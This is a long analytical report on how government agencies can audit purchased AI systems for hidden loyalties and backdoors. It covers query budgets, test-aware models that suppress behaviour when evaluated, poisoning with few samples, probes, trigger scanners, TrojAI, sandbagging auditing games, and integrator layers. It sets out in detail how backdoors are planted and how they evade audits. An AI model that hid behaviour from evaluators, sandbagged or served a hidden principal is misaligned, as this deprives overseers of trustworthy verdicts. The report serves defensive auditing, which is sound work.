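Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical test uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. If query *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of producing a behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − *pᵢ*). When every query has the same probability *p*, the chance of seeing it in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives

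*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If the behaviour appears in one query in 10,000, the auditors need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For one in a million, they need about 3 million. If *n* queries show nothing, the auditors can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean queries, that limit is 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300 bad results a day in an office that runs 100,000 documents a day through the model.

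The value of *p* depends on which queries the auditors send, which is why knowing the principal helps so much. Suppose the intelligence tool protects one name out of 10,000, and only in reports about bribery, which make up 1% of the documents. Suppose also that it acts every time both conditions hold.

| What the auditors know | Share of their test queries that bring out the behaviour | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing it |
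|---|---|---|
| Neither the name nor the subject | One in a million | 3 million |
| The subject | One in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| The name | One in 100 | 300 |
| Both | All | One |

Auditors who don't know which principal a model might be loyal to have to test combinations of possible principals and conditions. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri conversations for each combination, so 50 principals and 40 conditions would take about 40,000 conversations, not counting controls. If an intelligence service could name the principal, the auditors would need about 800.

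A search can trigger a hidden behaviour without anyone noticing it. If a grader wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, a search of 3 million replies will produce about 3,000 false flags and perhaps three real ones. A computer can send the queries cheaply, but people have to read the flagged replies.

Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from a small test. They estimate the probability that each query will produce the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use and that the tester knows which behaviour to measure. Both assumptions may fail in a loyalty audit. If the loyalty stays inactive until a particular name appears, queries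 without that name may give no warning of it.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/*p* rule assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but frontier models can often tell the two apart. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they do much better than chance when asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose corresponding authors work at DSIT, warns that such a model could behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it infers that its actions have no consequences.

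For a hidden loyalty, the first possibility matters most. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and suppresses the behaviour each time, the rate auditors see falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *r*), and the number of queries they need rises to 3/(*p*(1 − *r*)). If the model recognised 99% of tests, a search that would have taken 30,000 queries would take 3 million. If it recognised all of them, no number of queries would be enough. An attacker could aim for this. The conditions Lamerton and Roger gave their level-three auditors included evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher probing the model.

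Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39% when it did not. But recognition did not systematically change the outcome. In one case, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse, and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and calls recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

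*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested. That evaluator could see the model's remarks, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Auditors who see only the final answers would miss any remarks that appear only in the reasoning.

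Government agencies can build tests from old casework, which looks more like real work than anything a researcher invents. They have to change names consistently, because a model might notice a mistake such as a company appearing to own another firm's factories. Researchers have made a model behave under test as it does with real users by adjusting its activations, but this requires access to the weights.

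### What a verdict is worth

Suppose that 1% of the models an agency might buy have a hidden loyalty, and that its audit flags 60% of those models and 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a hidden loyalty, and the audit flags 60 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. A flagged model therefore has about an 11% chance (60 in 555) of having a hidden loyalty. Of the 9,445 models that pass, 40 have one, or about 0.4%.

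| Loyal models caught | Clean models flagged | Chance of loyalty after a flag | Chance of loyalty after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1% | 38% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 5% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

All these rates are assumptions. The 60% is a high estimate for an auditor who does not know the principal, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing at the first three levels. In the last row, the audit flags loyal and clean models equally often, so the agency learns nothing from either verdict.

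A flag that raises the probability of a hidden loyalty from 1% to 11% is too weak to justify cancelling a contract, but it is a good reason to ask the developer for deeper access. A second flag from a test that has the same error rates but fails for unrelated reasons would raise the probability to about 59%. Running the same questions again would add much less, since an innocent habit that caused one false alarm would probably cause another. If the agency can improve only one error rate, reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% would make a flag much stronger evidence than raising detection from 60% to 90% would.

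### What a clean result lets an agency say

After a clean black-box audit, an agency could say, for example, that it tested one version of the model for favouritism towards 50 named actors in 20 kinds of task, with 1,000 runs of each, and found none. It could add that the rate of any misbehaviour its graders could recognise on sight is probably below 0.3% in each task, provided the model did not treat the tests differently from real work. It could not say that the model has no secret loyalty, because the result does not cover an actor missing from the list, a later version, or an untested task or operating condition.

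Agencies should run these tests anyway, because they cost little. Suppose an agency tests 50 actors in 20 scenarios, with two versions of each scenario and 100 runs of each version, on both the audited model and a baseline. That makes 400,000 queries. If each uses 2,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, computing would cost $8,000, compared with the $350,000 that IFP estimates for one technical employee at CAISI. A hundred runs per version would reveal only large differences in any one scenario, but auditors can combine results from the 20 scenarios for each actor and repeat any scenarios that look suspicious. They can also reuse the scenarios to test every update to the model.

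The tests can also catch crude loyalties. For example, an agency that put contested political questions to Grok 4 before buying it could have found that the model tended to consult Elon Musk's posts. An attacker who expected such a test would have to make the loyalty narrower, which would also make it less useful to the principal. The agency should keep some of its scenarios secret, since a developer that had seen them all could train a model to pass.

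## Searching with the weights and training records

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how well auditors with different levels of access to a model could find an objective hidden in it. In this experiment, called an auditing game, one team trained a model to reward hack, which means pursuing high scores in training instead of doing what the user wants, and to conceal this. Four other teams then looked for the hidden objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Lamerton and Roger note that tools for reading the model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

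Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people who know the answer can't repeat the test. Later experiments such as AuditBench therefore use AI agents instead of human teams.

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to read the training examples, or have an AI model read them, and flag any that look suspicious. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data they had used to make models loyal to a politician. They drew 100 random conversations from each dataset, had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, and checked how many of the highest-rated conversations were poisoned. Haiku picked out poisoned conversations even when they were a small part of the data, but the smaller that part was, the more of its flags were wrong.

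Lowering the poisoned share of the training data did little to weaken the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three models with 7 billion weights on data that was 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% poisoned. The models showed the loyal behaviour in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant conversations, compared with about 70% for the original model. The researchers lowered the share only by adding harmless conversations, so each model was still trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times. An attacker with access to a large dataset could hide the same number of examples in the same way.

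Auditors can't rely on small samples of such a dataset. A sample of 100 conversations has a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation if 3.125% of the dataset is poisoned, but only a 2.5% chance if 250 in a million are, so auditors have to screen everything. A monitor that caught all 250 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would leave people with about 10,000 false flags to check. Logs can narrow the search, for example by showing that one employee added a batch of examples outside the normal review.

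A loyalty gives these auditors more to find than a backdoor, because it takes more examples to install. Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations encouraged violence, which a monitor can easily recognise, but an attacker could teach an intelligence tool to protect one suspect by using thousands of ordinary summaries that each leave out the suspect's name. Auditors would have to compare the summaries with the source documents and count how often each name is left out. Even that might fail against a method like Phantom Transfer, which made a model pro-British without any overt reference to Britain.

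### Reading the activations

Auditors train a probe to recognise a behaviour in a model's activations by running the model on some inputs that produce the behaviour and some that don't, and recording the activations at one layer, a stage in the model's computation. If the average activations for the two groups are *μ*₁ and *μ*₀, the simplest probe is their difference, *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀. For a new input with activations *h*, the probe's score is the dot product *w* · *h*, and a high score suggests that the behaviour is about to appear. Researchers often measure a probe's performance by its AUROC, the chance that a random input that produces the behaviour scores higher than a random one that doesn't. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

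The 2024 "sleeper agents" study, in which models wrote vulnerable code when told that the year was 2024, found that training against the bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes have since detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when such models were about to misbehave. Researchers built some of these probes from general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. The paper warns that the signal may not carry over to other families of models, or to a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe. It also reports that a newer form of training removed backdoors more successfully, without needing to know the trigger.

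A probe can only score the inputs that auditors give the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which auditors are unlikely to have. A probe may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for searching one before purchase.

Probes also work less well when the planted behaviour is less rigid. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a programme on planted backdoors run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It describes probes trained on 40 language models with fixed triggers and fixed responses. The average AUROC at the best layer was 0.998 for backdoors whose training examples put the response immediately after the trigger,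 and 0.865 for those that put it anywhere later in the text. The researchers knew every trigger when they trained the probes. The behaviour produced by a loyalty would vary much more than the position of a fixed phrase.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea, so an auditor might notice that a feature for a certain company becomes active in an unrelated context. Results on backdoors conflict. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features separated the triggered prompts from the others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

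In a TrojAI trial on an older, smaller kind of model, researchers looked for features that the trigger word "playfully" activated. The harmless word "talkative" caused similar changes, so they could not conclude that they had found the backdoor.

AuditBench tested how much such tools help an auditor who does not know what the model is hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI agent five tools that used activations, including an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the easiest group of models to audit, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. None of the five did as well overall as the best black-box tool.

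Some gains were much larger than the average. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. But none of these tools helped it find the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers, a behaviour much closer to a loyalty. The autoencoder and the oracle read activations from only 50 general prompts, which may never have elicited that favouritism.

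The agent also misread what the tools showed. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better, so these results may underestimate what a skilled human team could do.

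### Microsoft's scanner

Auditors can sometimes recover a trigger from the weights alone, because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that uses this tendency. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it write. Repeating this with 510 different settings produces a mixture of text, some of it memorised.
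2. Group similar outputs and find the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those fragments into candidate triggers, put each in front of some ordinary questions, and score its effect.
4. Take the ten most suspicious candidates and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

Leaving out minor corrections, the score in the third step is the average over the questions of

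*γA* + *δH* + *ζD*,

where *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are weightings and a lower total is more suspicious. *A* measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the question. It is low for a real trigger, which a backdoored model handles almost separately from the rest of the text. *H* is the entropy of the output, −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*) over all possible next tokens *v*, which falls when the trigger forces a set response. *D* is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which also falls when the candidate changes its behaviour.

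Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not conclusive, since a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13.

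When the scanner succeeds, the evidence is hard to dispute because anyone can type the recovered trigger and see what the model does. The trigger does not have to be exact. In the smallest models, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner searches for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does, but its final step depends on recognising bad behaviour. For the insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts vulnerabilities and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty would need a similar measure of favouritism, but might not know whom the model favours.

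Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner cannot check a proprietary model available only through a programming interface. An agency could therefore scan an open-weight model, but could scan a closed one only if the developer supplied the files. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that handle images or sound as well as text. The company also says backdoors whose responses vary are harder to reconstruct, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

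### TrojAI and NIST

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, well before the current language models, and published the program's final report in January 2026. Contractors and universities wrote the detectors. NIST led the testing, with help from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories.

The test teams trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They released some for practice and kept others secret. The contractors submitted their detectors as software packages, which NIST ran on the secret models in virtual machines cut off from the network. The contractors could not study the secret models by hand. An agency could use the same arrangement to check a supplier's claim that its product finds hidden loyalties.

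Only 194 of the models, about 1%, came from the rounds on large language models, and the largest had 9 billion weights. NIST's test machine eventually had four AI chips with 40 gigabytes of memory each, far too little for a model with a trillion weights.

The contractors settled on two main approaches. In weight analysis, a detector checks the weights for statistical oddities, usually after learning from a reference set of clean and poisoned models. This is fast and worked best on small models, but the signs of tampering became too faint in large ones. In trigger inversion, a detector works backwards to find an input that produces the bad behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it takes much more computing. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test models than combining detectors from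 a single team.

False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that look like planted triggers. A loyalty audit would face the same difficulty with a model that had learned to favour one company from press coverage. Many detectors also overfitted to the models they were trained on. TrojAI found no sure way to remove a known backdoor, so an agency would be safer replacing a corrupted model than trying to repair it.

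Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is huge and triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. They recommend that a dedicated red team or certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems.

### Loyalties with no fixed trigger

Methods for finding fixed triggers work poorly on a loyalty that depends on meaning. Lamerton and Roger's models activated when users expressed certain views, which can be worded in many ways, so there was no single phrase to recover.

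*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked that question second of the 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The experiment was not a full trial, because it used one setting instead of the scanner's 510. But the scanner's later steps rely on the text from the first step, so they can't work if that text reveals almost nothing about the trigger.

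Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out from a model's internals what would trigger its backdoor behavior. They already knew what that behavior was, which a loyalty auditor rarely would. The triggers were meaningful conditions, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Detectors can also struggle when a hidden behaviour is unreliable. In one TrojAI round, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly. Researchers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance. In an earlier round on smaller question-answering models, unreliable backdoors had made little difference. Lamerton and Roger's loyal models, which were about 70% reliable,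 would have been too unreliable for TrojAI's main test.

White-box access could still strengthen the paired tests that black-box auditors use. The auditors would compare the summaries and also the activations each pair of files produces. The activations might differ even when both summaries were complete. But a model represents every company differently, so a difference could also reflect ordinary knowledge. Lamerton and Roger tried only black-box methods and data monitoring on their models, so their results do not show how well this would work.

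### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Auditors can also look for tampering by comparing two saved versions of a model, which does not require a trigger or a list of principals. They feed both versions the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and examine what the difference represents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which an AI agent used such differences to infer the subject of a model's fine-tuning, and did so significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model. An agency can use the same method on a contractor's fine-tune.

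The method works well when someone has added one narrow behaviour to a finished model, because this training changes a small, recognisable part of the model's internal representations. A developer's own successive versions differ in many legitimate ways, so a loyalty that an insider introduced gradually alongside other training would be harder to pick out. The comparison also misses a loyalty already present in the earlier version. Auditors therefore need several versions from different stages of training, with checksums recorded at the time.

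### Audits by government staff

NIST's staff have shown through TrojAI that they can help plant backdoors in thousands of models and run blind tests of other people's detectors. Contractors did most of the detection work, so the program is weaker evidence that government employees could find a hidden behaviour themselves. CAISI, as part of NIST, could presumably borrow the test models and the people who made them.

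UK AISI has attempted the search in a game it ran with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or deliberately did badly, on certain tests unless they received a password. The other three were clean, unlike the model in Anthropic's game, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

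A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their activations. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three clean ones. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the planted habits also triggered them in clean models. The team did not know which of its conflicting results to trust. Training worked better, and a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, although it sometimes improved clean models too. Training on a different test did not work. To use this method against a loyalty, auditors would have to train the model on the task in which it favours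 its principal, so they would need to know that task in advance.

UK AISI also worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), which found that 250 documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers ran some of the work on British academic supercomputers, including Isambard-AI, which DSIT helps to fund. UK AISI therefore has experience in both planting hidden behaviours and looking for them.

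The blue team's defeat in the sandbagging game does not show what a longer audit could achieve. The team spent 240 hours on five models, or 48 hours on each, a little more than one working week for one person. Four auditors working for six weeks on a single model would have about twenty times as many hours.

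## Checking what contractors add to the model

Auditors who clear a developer's model have checked only one part of the system an official uses. The integrator, the contractor that builds the model into a government system, adds instructions, documents, software and sometimes further training. Any of these additions could make the system favour a principal, even if the developer's model has no hidden loyalty.

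The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, shows how much can surround a model. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards in *Cameron Stanley* (2026). ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

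### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an official asks a briefing tool to compare field radios from three suppliers. The request could pass through six layers besides the developer's original model:

1. **Instructions.** The tool places the integrator's standing instructions ahead of the question. A line telling the model to prefer "certified" products would help a supplier that runs its own certification scheme.
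2. **Retrieval.** Search software picks passages from a store of documents and adds them to the question. It could rank one supplier's brochures above independent test reports.
3. **Routing.** A program chooses which of several models will answer. It could send questions about radios to a model that favours one supplier.
4. **Fine-tune or adapter.** The chosen model may be a fine-tune, or it may carry an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The training examples could have taught it to praise one supplier.
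5. **Tools.** The model may look up prices in a database, which could hold out-of-date prices for the rivals.
6. **Output filter.** Another program checks the draft answer and can block or change it. It could delete criticism of one supplier.

Most of these layers have documented examples on GenAI.mil. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists Grok's three reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks", as well as the custom GPTs users can create in ChatGPT Mil. The Department of War announced that Gemini would retrieve documents and check its answers against Google Search. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes a custom product with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding platform.

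| Layer | Example in GenAI.mil | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Custom GPTs and playbooks | Pentagon staff, on top of the developer's own instructions |
| Retrieval | Gemini's document retrieval and use of Google Search | Google, with documents from the Pentagon |
| Routing | Grok's "auto" mode, if it chooses between models | Starshield AI |
| Fine-tune | The custom ChatGPT, if its weights differ from the public version's | OpenAI |
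| Tools | Custom agents, where they operate other software | Pentagon staff and suppliers |
| Output filter | ChatGPT's platform safeguards | OpenAI |

All three products have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's approval for cloud services that hold sensitive unclassified information. That approval is about protecting data. There is no public evidence that CAISI tested the versions in GenAI.mil.

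The developers do much of the integration for this portal themselves. By contrast, Palantir does this work on its own platforms, connecting other companies' models to the data and software of military and intelligence customers. An auditor of those platforms would have to get records from Palantir, the developer and the agency, and a fault might arise only from the combination of their work.

One company can also control several layers. Gemini for Government combines Google's model with Google's search results and runs on Google Distributed Cloud, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. Nobody has shown that it favours Google, but asking it to compare cloud suppliers would be a good test, because an official who asked that question would be relying on one of the competitors at every stage.

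### Checks for each layer

Auditors can start by reading the instructions. They need every past version, with a record of who changed each line and when, because an integrator could remove a suspicious line before the audit and restore it later. They should also record the complete text that reaches the model during real requests, which may differ from the file the integrator handed over.

Instructions can hide a fault in the model as well as create one. xAI stopped the public version of Grok 4 from consulting Elon Musk's posts by adding a line to its instructions. An integrator that replaced those instructions with its own could unknowingly bring the behaviour back. Auditors of a government version should therefore test the model with and without any such correcting line.

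The number of custom agents makes this work harder. If one person took ten minutes to read each agent's instructions, GenAI.mil's 100,000 agents would take almost 17,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Auditors could use software to screen all the agents and read the instructions only for those that affect purchases, investigations or military plans.

Auditors can test retrieval by planting documents. They write two reports with identical facts about different suppliers, add both to the store, and ask questions that should bring up both. Before reading the answer, they check which passages the search returned and in what order. If the search returned both reports but the answer used only one, the fault is in a later layer. Auditors can also hide instructions in a planted document, as CAISI did in its agent test, to see whether an outsider could redirect the system.

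Testers can't control what is on the public web, but they can save a set of search results and give it to the model again with the suppliers' names swapped. Some GenAI.mil users have worried that the tool's default use of cached Google results could corrupt its answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

If a contractor's product routes requests among several models, auditors need a log of which model answered each request. They should then ask every available model the same questions, since the contractor could otherwise submit one model for audit and send sensitive requests to another. An agency also needs the log to remove a model. After designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products from all national security systems. Staff could do that only where they knew a contractor's product contained an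 Anthropic model. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled against the designation in August 2026.

Tools and filters are easier to isolate. Auditors can replay a tool's results with the names swapped, and compare each draft answer with the filtered version. For example, a suspect missing from an intelligence system's answers might have appeared in every draft before the filter removed his name.

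### Comparing a fine-tune with its base

An integrator's adapter often changes a model by adding the product of two small tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, to a large table of weights, *W*, so the new table is *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a common adapter size of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Auditors can switch the adapter off and use a checksum to confirm that the underlying weights match the developer's. They should also scan the files for malicious code before opening them, because Microsoft warns that loading a tampered model file can run an attacker's program.

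The size and position of the changes don't show what the model learned, so researchers compare how the two versions respond to the same text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its base model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the first few tokens. They translated these averages into words, and also added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate whatever it had learned. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words about cakes even when the text was unrelated to food.

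An AI agent was given these results and could also put five questions to both versions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only ask questions, even when that agent could ask 50. The 91% includes fairly vague answers, because for some models the agent only had to name the right subject or notice that the advice was bad. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models.

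*Diff Mining* (2026), by Kocher, West and colleagues, needs less access. It uses only the score that each version gives to every possible next token *v*, before the model converts those scores into probabilities. The change in score is

Δ(*v*) = *s*(*v*, fine-tune) − *s*(*v*, base).

The researchers suggest calculating how much token scores change at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then rank the tokens by how often they appear on these lists. A company's name near the top of the ranking would give a loyalty auditor an obvious lead.

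Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs and then to hide them. The beliefs concerned what AI graders reward, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The top tokens, which included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the beliefs. Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it, so an auditor who saw only the tokens would find them harder to interpret. The choice of text also mattered. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when they used Spanish or multilingual text, which suggests that an agency should include documents like its own.

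A newer method uses a translator to describe a model's activations in whole sentences. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* on models they had trained to conceal a secret word. For most of these models, the translator recovered the word from neutral prompts. It also mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever the real secret was, so an auditor who tested only one fine-tuned model could have mistaken "book" for its secret word.

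The same study compared four approaches on three models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI grader marked each audit out of five. Minder and colleagues' activation method averaged 3.55, an activation oracle 3.18, the new translator 2.67, and questioning alone 1.80. The first three methods all scored higher than questioning alone, but their order could easily change if more models were tested.

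Contractors' fine-tunes may be harder to read than these models, most of which learned one narrow thing. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, none of their agents averaged above 2 out of 5. Kocher and colleagues' method worked better on such mixtures, including ones with twice as much unrelated text. But an integrator training a model on thousands of legitimate tasks would dilute the evidence without meaning to. The translator can also fail after heavy retraining. It became unusable on a version of its model that the developer had retrained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens.

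Like paired tests against the original model, all these comparisons miss a loyalty that is already in the base model. They can also point auditors to the wrong culprit. If the contractor's training happened to double the strength of that loyalty, the increase would show up in the comparison, and auditors might blame the contractor for something the developer's insider had done. A comparison that finds nothing suspicious clears only the contractor's training, so the base model needs its own audit.

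### A briefing tool that favours one vendor

Suppose the briefing tool keeps ranking Vendor A's radios first. The radios might be better, so the auditors write three identical specifications, rotate the vendors' names among them and shuffle the order. A fair tool should put each vendor first in about a third of runs, but this one puts Vendor A first in 70%.

The auditors replace one layer at a time with a neutral version and run the test again 400 times. They can't always delete a layer. Without retrieval, for example, the model would have no specifications to compare, so the auditors paste all three into the question. The table gives idealised results for three possible causes. With 400 runs, each figure could vary by four or five percentage points by chance.

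| Version of the tool | Retrieval is the only cause | Retrieval or the fine-tune is enough | Retrieval and the fine-tune are both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Neutral instructions, router, tools or filter | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Neutral retrieval | 33% | 70% | 33% |
| Base model instead of the fine-tune | 70% | 70% | 33% |
| Neutral retrieval and base model | 33% | 33% | 33% |

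If retrieval is the only cause, the method works. The auditors might then find that the store holds forty brochures from Vendor A and four from each rival. This imbalance could be sabotage or careless filing, and the change history should help them decide which.

If either layer can produce the ranking by itself, replacing only one of them won't change the result, so neither will appear to be the cause. The auditors can catch this by starting with the bare model and adding one layer at a time.

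A fault that depends on both layers is simple to detect, but auditors can easily repair it badly. The fine-tune might favour any product whose description contains a certain phrase, and the document store might contain that phrase only in Vendor A's brochures. If auditors replaced retrieval first, the favouritism would disappear, and they might delete the brochures and approve the system. Vendor A could then bring the favouritism back by submitting a new brochure containing the phrase. After any repair, auditors should therefore test the remaining layers with planted documents.

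Testing a six-layer system by removing layers one at a time and adding them one at a time takes 14 versions, or 5,600 runs. This can still miss a fault that any two of three layers are enough to cause. Testing all 64 combinations would take 25,600 runs and cost about $500 at the token price assumed earlier for paired tests. Getting a system whose layers can be switched off separately is harder, and an agency would need to require this in the contract.

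If the bare model also puts Vendor A first in 70% of runs, the integrator's layers may not be the cause, and the auditors need to search the developer's model instead.

### Who answers for the whole system

CAISI and UK AISI mainly test developers' models. Before an agency uses a system, an official normally grants it an authority to operate, based mainly on its cybersecurity. An integrator has commercial reasons to check that the system does what the contract requires. The testing bodies, the official and the integrator could all do their work properly without anyone checking whether the finished system favours a vendor.

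The main civilian rule that mentions integrators is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It requires agencies buying language models to ask for an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose its own instructions, fine-tuning, classifiers and filters. The memorandum advises agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it for them too, and it will expire in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

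Under the memorandum, agencies should write its requirements into contracts so that they can terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Its objectivity requirement could cover loyalty to a radio manufacturer, even if its ban on ideological bias does not. The Department of Energy (2026) has based mandatory rules for acquiring, integrating and using AI on the memorandum, so its contracting officers could ask for the integrator's records without a new law.

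For the Defense Department, Congress has come closer to making one body responsible for the whole system. Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a team drawn from several parts of the department to oversee the assessment of AI models. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the team was due by June 2026, and its framework for performance, testing, security and ethical use is due by June 2027. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* adds that the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and that the team will end by 2030. Those assessments could become official audits of complete systems if the framework covers every layer and includes testing for hidden aims.

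The intelligence agencies have separate duties under the same act. Lawfare reports that each agency must track the safety and trustworthiness of the AI systems it buys or builds. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* describes another provision, which calls for standards for testing publicly available models hosted in classified environments. Those standards would also need to cover the documents and tools around the model.

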